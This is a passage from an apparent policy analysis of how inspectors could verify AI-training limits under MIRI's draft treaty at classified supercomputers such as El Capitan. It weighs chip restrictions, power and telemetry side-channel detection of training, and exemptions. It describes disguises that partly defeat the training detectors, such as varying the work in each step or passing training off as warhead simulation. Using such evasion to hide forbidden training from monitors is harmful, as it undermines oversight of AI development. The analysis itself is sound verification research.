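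MIRI also suggests restricting the chips themselves. The technical body could limit the precision of their arithmetic to separate AI from other work. This might suit El Capitan, because physical simulations mostly need 64-bit numbers and AI doesn't, and its MI300A chips are 16 times slower at 64 bits than at 16. But a machine locked into 64-bit arithmetic would still reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and the lock would work only if Livermore's own engineers couldn't undo it.

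Limiting the traffic between chips would do more to prevent training, but it would also severely hamper large physical simulations, whose parts have to exchange data constantly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. This setup could run a trained language model but not train a large one. It would also rule out jobs like Livermore's Miranda simulation, which ran on 16,384 chips across 4,096 nodes.

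The draft would give the United States and China each a veto over the technical body's decisions. If the body couldn't verify El Capitan and ordered Livermore to switch it off, the United States could block the order, and China could do the same for its own weapons computers, although MIRI probably didn't intend the veto for this purpose. The two countries with the largest secret programmes could then each protect a secret programme from inspection, and the other could respond only by spying, imposing sanctions or withdrawing from the agreement.

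### Recognising a workload from outside

Inspectors might not need to see the code if they could recognise AI training from a distance. In several experiments, this has worked well when nobody tried to hide the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The classifiers used data from the MIT Supercloud, a university cluster, including power use, network traffic, and how busy the processors and memory were.

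Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a single Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings, each at 10 million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the point in each step when the program updates the model's parameters.

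They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and made another 680 recordings. The method still worked against many of the disguises but not all, according to a later paper by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

Chips also record their own power use, memory use and activity, and these records are much easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used such data to detect training. Its tests covered 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 with no machine learning. Kimpson and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy with one reading a second, but only 43% to 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An inspector would also have to trust the readings from the operator's chips. More detailed counters exist, but WAVE, one system that reads them, makes a program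 take 13 to 54 times as long, which is too slow for a busy supercomputer.

Kimpson and colleagues studied the least intrusive option, a power meter on the supply to a whole building. Chips training a large model calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. The timing of this cycle drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a method from sonar for tracking a drifting signal. They tested it on five-minute stretches of simulated power data for a data centre that claimed to be running inference.

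When the operator made no attempt to hide training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the stretches that contained no main training run. A day has 288 such stretches, so a site with no main training run would produce about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings lowers the rate to one false alarm per thousand runs. If inspectors applied that test every day to the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database, they would still get a false alarm about every ten days.

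The researchers also tried eight disguises. Only one beat the method: varying the amount of work in each step wildly. It hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute stretches, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. At that rate, an 18-hour run on El Capitan would take between 34 and 65 hours, giving the meter more chances to catch it. It is unknown whether the percentage increase would be as large for a big model.

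These results are encouraging for a commercial data centre that claims to serve chatbot users, but they don't carry over easily to El Capitan. A weapons code also runs in a regular cycle, because the processors exchange results with their neighbours after each time step. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their meter detects a regular cycle, which other kinds of work may share. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the same point about climate models and molecular simulations, which power readings alone can't distinguish from AI training. A meter at Livermore might therefore mistake ordinary warhead work for training, and after enough false alarms inspectors would learn to ignore them. A laboratory could then train a forbidden model and pass it off as warhead work.

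Gargiulo and Kulp's chip-level method did include non-AI programs, so it might do better. But El Capitan has 46,080 chips of a different make, and at two bytes a reading the probes would produce nearly a terabyte of data every second. Livermore could at least help test whether the idea works by recording the power draw of unclassified codes such as Ares and Miranda on Tuolumne, which has the same chips as El Capitan, and letting researchers train a classifier on the results.

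### What the monitoring would leak

The signals that reveal AI training would also reveal details of weapons work. Even a building's power meter would show when El Capitan was busy, how long its largest jobs ran and when activity surged, none of which Livermore publishes. An analyst could compare the surges with the public schedule for the W80-4 warhead and guess which problems worried the designers.

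The length of a simulation's time steps might reveal more. It depends mainly on the number of cells and the amount of physics the code calculates in each. Outsiders can find out how fast unclassified codes run on the same chips, so they could use the length of a step to estimate how finely the laboratory divides a simulated warhead into cells. This would be difficult because El Capitan usually runs many jobs at once and their patterns would overlap, but a foreign intelligence service would have years of readings to work with.

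Inspectors couldn't solve the problem by using a slower meter, even though it would reveal less. Kimpson and colleagues found that their meter works only if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over half a second or less. That is fast enough to show the steps of any simulation whose time steps last about a second or longer.

Closer monitoring would reveal more classified information. Researchers were identifying programs on supercomputers by their power draw well before anyone proposed doing so for AI treaties, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a 2020 study on the subject. A probe on each chip might show which kind of code was running and when it moved from one part of the calculation to the next. A tap on the network would reveal far more, because the data passing between El Capitan's chips includes the state of the simulated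 warhead.

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem with warheads. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* cites a review of the two main approaches. An attribute system checks for a property that any warhead should have, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. A template system compares the object with one that everyone already accepts as genuine. In both systems, the inspector sees only a yes or a no, not the measurements.

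A sealed box of this kind could monitor El Capitan's power supply and light a red lamp if it detected training. Both sides would have to inspect the box, because Livermore would worry that it was recording data and inspectors would worry that Livermore had rigged it. They would also have to agree on what to do when the lamp came on, since the obvious next step is to look at the workload, which the box was meant to make unnecessary.

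### Declaring, checking or exempting

One view is that states should declare capacity first and address workloads later. MIRI's plan for implementing its agreement starts with confidence-building and transparency measures, and the UN board suggests beginning with simpler steps such as self-reporting. Declarations are easy to make, while most of the technology for checking workloads isn't ready. Inspectors also need to know where the chips are before they can monitor them, and compute accounting can't begin without the capacity figure.

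A capacity declaration's value as evidence of compliance depends on how the limit compares with what the machine could do between inspections. El Capitan could break MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations over a weekend without changing anything in its declaration, so the declared figure proves nothing about compliance with that limit. Under a limit of 10^27, the figure would be fairly good evidence, because El Capitan would need two years of doing nothing else to train a model that large, and the people running the warhead programme would surely notice.

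If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, in about two years a run of 10^26 operations will produce what takes 10^27 now. El Capitan could complete the smaller run in 73 days. A government that relied on capacity declarations would have to keep lowering its limit, and eventually the limit would be so low that only workload checks would be adequate. The declared figure can also be too low, because the owner of a classified machine could leave out chips or add some later.

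The remaining possibility is to exempt classified machines from workload checks but keep them small. At 35% of its peak speed, one H100 performs about 1.1 × 10^22 operations in a year, so a state could exempt machines of up to

limit ÷ (1.1 × 10^22)

A site with fewer than about 90 H100-equivalents couldn't reach MIRI's limit within a year, and El Capitan is 500 times that size. If the limit were 10^27 operations, the threshold would be about 90,000 H100-equivalents, and El Capitan would be half that size.

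An exemption of that size would be fairly easy to police from outside. Inspectors could count the chips before the owner connected the machine to a classified network, as they could have done at Livermore before March 2025, and monitor the power supply afterward. The 85 megawatts available to Livermore's computers would power about 100,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, so the limit would be hard to exceed there until more efficient chips arrive. El Capitan's workload could stay secret, and the laboratory could continue training its assistants.

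The danger is that every government would find a reason to classify its AI clusters. An exemption for weapons laboratories would probably spread to intelligence agencies and then to military AI, which is what other governments most want to know about. Limiting the size of each exempt computer wouldn't solve this, because a state could build many of them and use them together. The weapons laboratories have shown with Chandler that three sites can train one model without sharing their data. The limit would therefore have to apply to the combined capacity of a country's exempt computers, and Mission would have to fit within the capacity remaining after El Capitan and Venado were counted.
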